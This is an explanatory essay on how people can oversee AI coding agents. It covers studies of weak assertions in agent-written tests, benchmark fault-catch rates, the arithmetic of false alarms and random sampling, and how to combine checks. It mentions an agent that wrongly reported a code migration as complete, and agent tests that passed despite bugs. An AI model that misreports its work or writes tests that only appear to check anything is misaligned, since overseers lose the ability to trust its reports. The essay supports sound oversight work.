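Agents now write many of the tests for their own code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files from 33,596 code contributions. Five coding agents made these contributions to 2,807 public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars each. A program searched the added lines for *assertions*, the statements that make a test fail if something is wrong, and sorted the changes into eight categories. The examples in the table are for a checkout page.

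| What the added lines check | Rating | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | weak | The test opens the page |
| Something exists | weak | There is a Pay button |
| A true-or-false condition, with no value compared | weak | "Button visible" is true |
| A stand-in function received a call | weak | The page called a fake payment service |
| The output matches a stored snapshot | weak | The page's HTML is the same as before |
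| A value | strong | The total is €42.50 |
| An error, a type or the contents of a collection | strong | An invalid card number causes an error |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | strong | The total is right and an invalid card causes an error |

Overall, 80.2% of the changes contained only weak checks or none. This probably overstates the problem, because an agent that edits an existing file may leave good assertions in place without adding any. Among new files, where this can't happen, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

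The ratings measure the form of a check, not its usefulness. A test that the Pay button is visible is rated weak even though it could catch a serious fault, and a test can be rated strong while comparing the total with the wrong number. The program's ratings differed from human labels on 13.3% of a sample. The data end in July 2025 and 65% of the contributions came from Codex, so the overall figure may not apply to current agents.

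*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured what tests written by newer models caught. Agents received detailed specifications for 165 applications and had to write a full test suite for each without seeing the code. The researchers ran the tests on an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking one requirement. Separately, the agents wrote the applications from the same specifications.

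| Model | Seeded faults caught | Tests that were valid | Reference tests that the model's own application passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents were much better at building the software than at testing it. In one case, the specification required a command to accept several files, and the mutant ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol had tested the command with only one file, so its test missed the bug.

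These mutants were unusually hard to catch. The researchers had refined them until 73% failed exactly one reference test, whereas many ordinary faults break several things at once. A score of 55.5% therefore doesn't mean the tests would miss nearly half of ordinary faults.

Telling an agent which testing method to use may not help. In a September 2026 experiment, *agentic testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for the Zstd compression format under 26 instructions, with 160 runs for each. Agents with no instructions about testing did better than average. Those told to use metamorphic testing checked some reasonable relations, but not in the areas where they often made mistakes. Those told to use differential testing never built two complete versions to compare. When they wrote a smaller part twice, they often repeated the same bug in both copies.

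### How many outputs people have to inspect

Suppose agents deliver 1,000 charts, 50 of which are faulty, and the checks flag 80% of the faulty charts and 10% of the acceptable ones. People then have to inspect 135 flagged charts, of which 40 (about 30%) are faulty and 95 are acceptable. Another 10 faulty charts remain among the 865 that passed.

In general, if a share π of N outputs is faulty, the catch rate is c and the false-alarm rate is f, the expected number of flagged outputs is:

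flagged = N(πc + (1 − π)f)

The share of flagged outputs that are really faulty is πc / (πc + (1 − π)f). It falls quickly as faults become rarer, even if the checks work just as well:

| Faulty charts per 1,000 | Flagged | Really faulty among the flagged | Flagged charts per real fault | Faulty charts that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 240 | 160 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 50 | 135 | 40 | 3.4 | 10 |
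| 10 | 107 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| 1 | 101 | 0.8 | 126 | 0.2 |

A better agent therefore reduces its overseer's work by less than it reduces faults. When the number of faulty charts falls from 50 to 10, people still have to inspect 107 charts instead of 135, and 99 of those 107 are false alarms. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may also become careless and approve the few charts that are faulty. With 10 faulty charts, halving the false-alarm rate would cut inspections from 107 to about 58, while catching every fault would add only two.

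The false-alarm rate here is the share of acceptable outputs that the checks flag. Many studies instead report the share of flags that are false alarms, such as the 44% for Maaz and colleagues' bug-finding agent. By the second definition, the rate in the example with 50 faulty charts is 70%.

An overseer who inspects only the flagged charts can't tell how many faults the checks missed. The 80% catch rate presumably came from seeded faults, and the checks may do worse on real ones. The overseer should also inspect a random sample of the charts that passed. A sample of 100 would have about a 71% chance of including at least one of the 10 faulty charts.

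If all 100 sampled charts were fine, the overseer could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that no more than about 3% of the passes were faulty. But 3% of the 865 passes is 26 charts, so the checks might have caught only 40 of 66 faulty charts, or 61%. A sample of 300 with no faults would lower the upper limit to about 1%. Smaller samples can still reveal a serious failure early, and results from successive deliveries can be combined if the agent and the checks stay the same.

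The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose charts that look suspicious, they may find more faults, but they can't use the result to estimate how many remain. They can inspect suspicious charts as well, as long as they count them separately.

### Combining checks

Checks that each miss many faults can work well in combination, but adding their catch rates overstates the result because some catch the same faults. In Ravi and Coblenz's study, unit tests caught 85% of the detected faults and property-based tests caught 29%, which adds to 114%. The totals imply that 222 faults were caught by both kinds of test. The overlap was much greater in Canedo's simulator, where the property-based tests caught almost nothing new.

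Suppose three checks catch 60%, 50% and 40% of faults. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss a fault is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%, so together they catch 88%. If the weaker checks catch only faults that the strongest one also catches, the total stays at 60%. Checks written by similar models may overlap more than expected, since capable models tend to share mistakes. The only reliable way to find the total is to run all the checks on the same seeded faults and count each caught fault once, even if several checks catch it.

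False alarms accumulate too. If each of the three checks raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable charts, independently of the others, at least one will do so on 27%. With 950 acceptable charts, that is about 257 false alarms. The overseer could instead flag a chart only when it fails at least two checks. That would cut the false alarms to about 27 but lower the catch rate from 88% to 50%. This would be a bad trade for the faults in the earlier table, because often only one check can detect them.

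One check can also close a loophole that another leaves open. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, argues that overseers should leave agents as little freedom as possible to do a job badly. Regehr had OpenAI's Codex write functions that a compiler uses to work out facts about a program's values. Such a function should be *sound*, meaning it never reports anything false, and *precise*, meaning it reports as much as it can. A check for soundness alone would pass a function that reports nothing, and a check for precision alone could reward one that reports false facts. With tools that measured both, Codex produced better functions than Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in the research group's earlier work.

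An overseer can use similar pairs for visual work, with one check against doing too little and another against doing too much:

| Against doing too little | Against doing too much |
| --- | --- |
| Every fertiliser in the data has a bar | Every bar stands for a fertiliser in the data |
| Changing the eight-week heights changes the chart | Shuffling the rows does not change it |
| The Pay button is visible at every width | No unrelated elements overlap at any width |

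A blank page fails every check in the left column that applies to it, and a page crammed with extra elements will probably fail a check in the right column. But a wrong output can still pass both checks in each pair. For example, a chart could have exactly the right bars, respond to the right data and ignore the order of the rows, yet show medians instead of averages.

Regehr also warns that even a large collection of fixed tests is weak. Claude's C compiler passed GCC's demanding test suite but still had 34 bugs that made it mistranslate programs. Regehr thinks random program generators such as Csmith would have caught these bugs during development. He knows of no automatic check for an interface's polish and sees human oversight as the only general solution, although an agent can sometimes copy an existing interface.

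### Do seeded faults resemble the faults agents make?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) explains that researchers seed faults because the full set of real faults in a program is usually unknowable. *Teralizer* cites earlier research in which mutation scores, the share of seeded faults that tests catch, correlated with the ability to detect real faults. But the correlation doesn't mean that tests catch the same share of real faults as seeded ones, and agents may make different mistakes from human programmers.

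Some of the agents' mistakes look like standard mutants. In the Zstd experiment, many agents combined two numbers with a bitwise "or" where the format required addition. A mutation tool could easily imitate this mistake. Agents also often wrote a stream of bits in the wrong order. Some of their tests used data that read the same in both directions, so those tests passed despite the error.

Other mistakes are omissions. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes an experiment modelled on a real case in which an agent wrongly reported that a code migration was complete. The researchers removed one behavioural check from finished rewrites of real code and asked agents to verify the work. When the code had only moved to new files, the agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. In a rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions. An overseer who seeded omissions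 only in simple tasks would therefore greatly overestimate the catch rate.

Small edits poorly imitate the more serious faults in agents' visual work, such as invented data or a misread request. The overseer has to insert these faults deliberately, for example by replacing a simulation's results with a smooth curve or plotting a plausible but wrong column.

The best source of realistic faults is probably the agents' own past work. kqr suggests finding small changes that fixed real bugs and reversing them. An overseer can do the same by saving the faulty version of a chart or page whenever an agent has to correct it. This collection will still be biased towards faults that are easy to find, so it is especially valuable to add faults that people discover in random samples of work that passed the checks.
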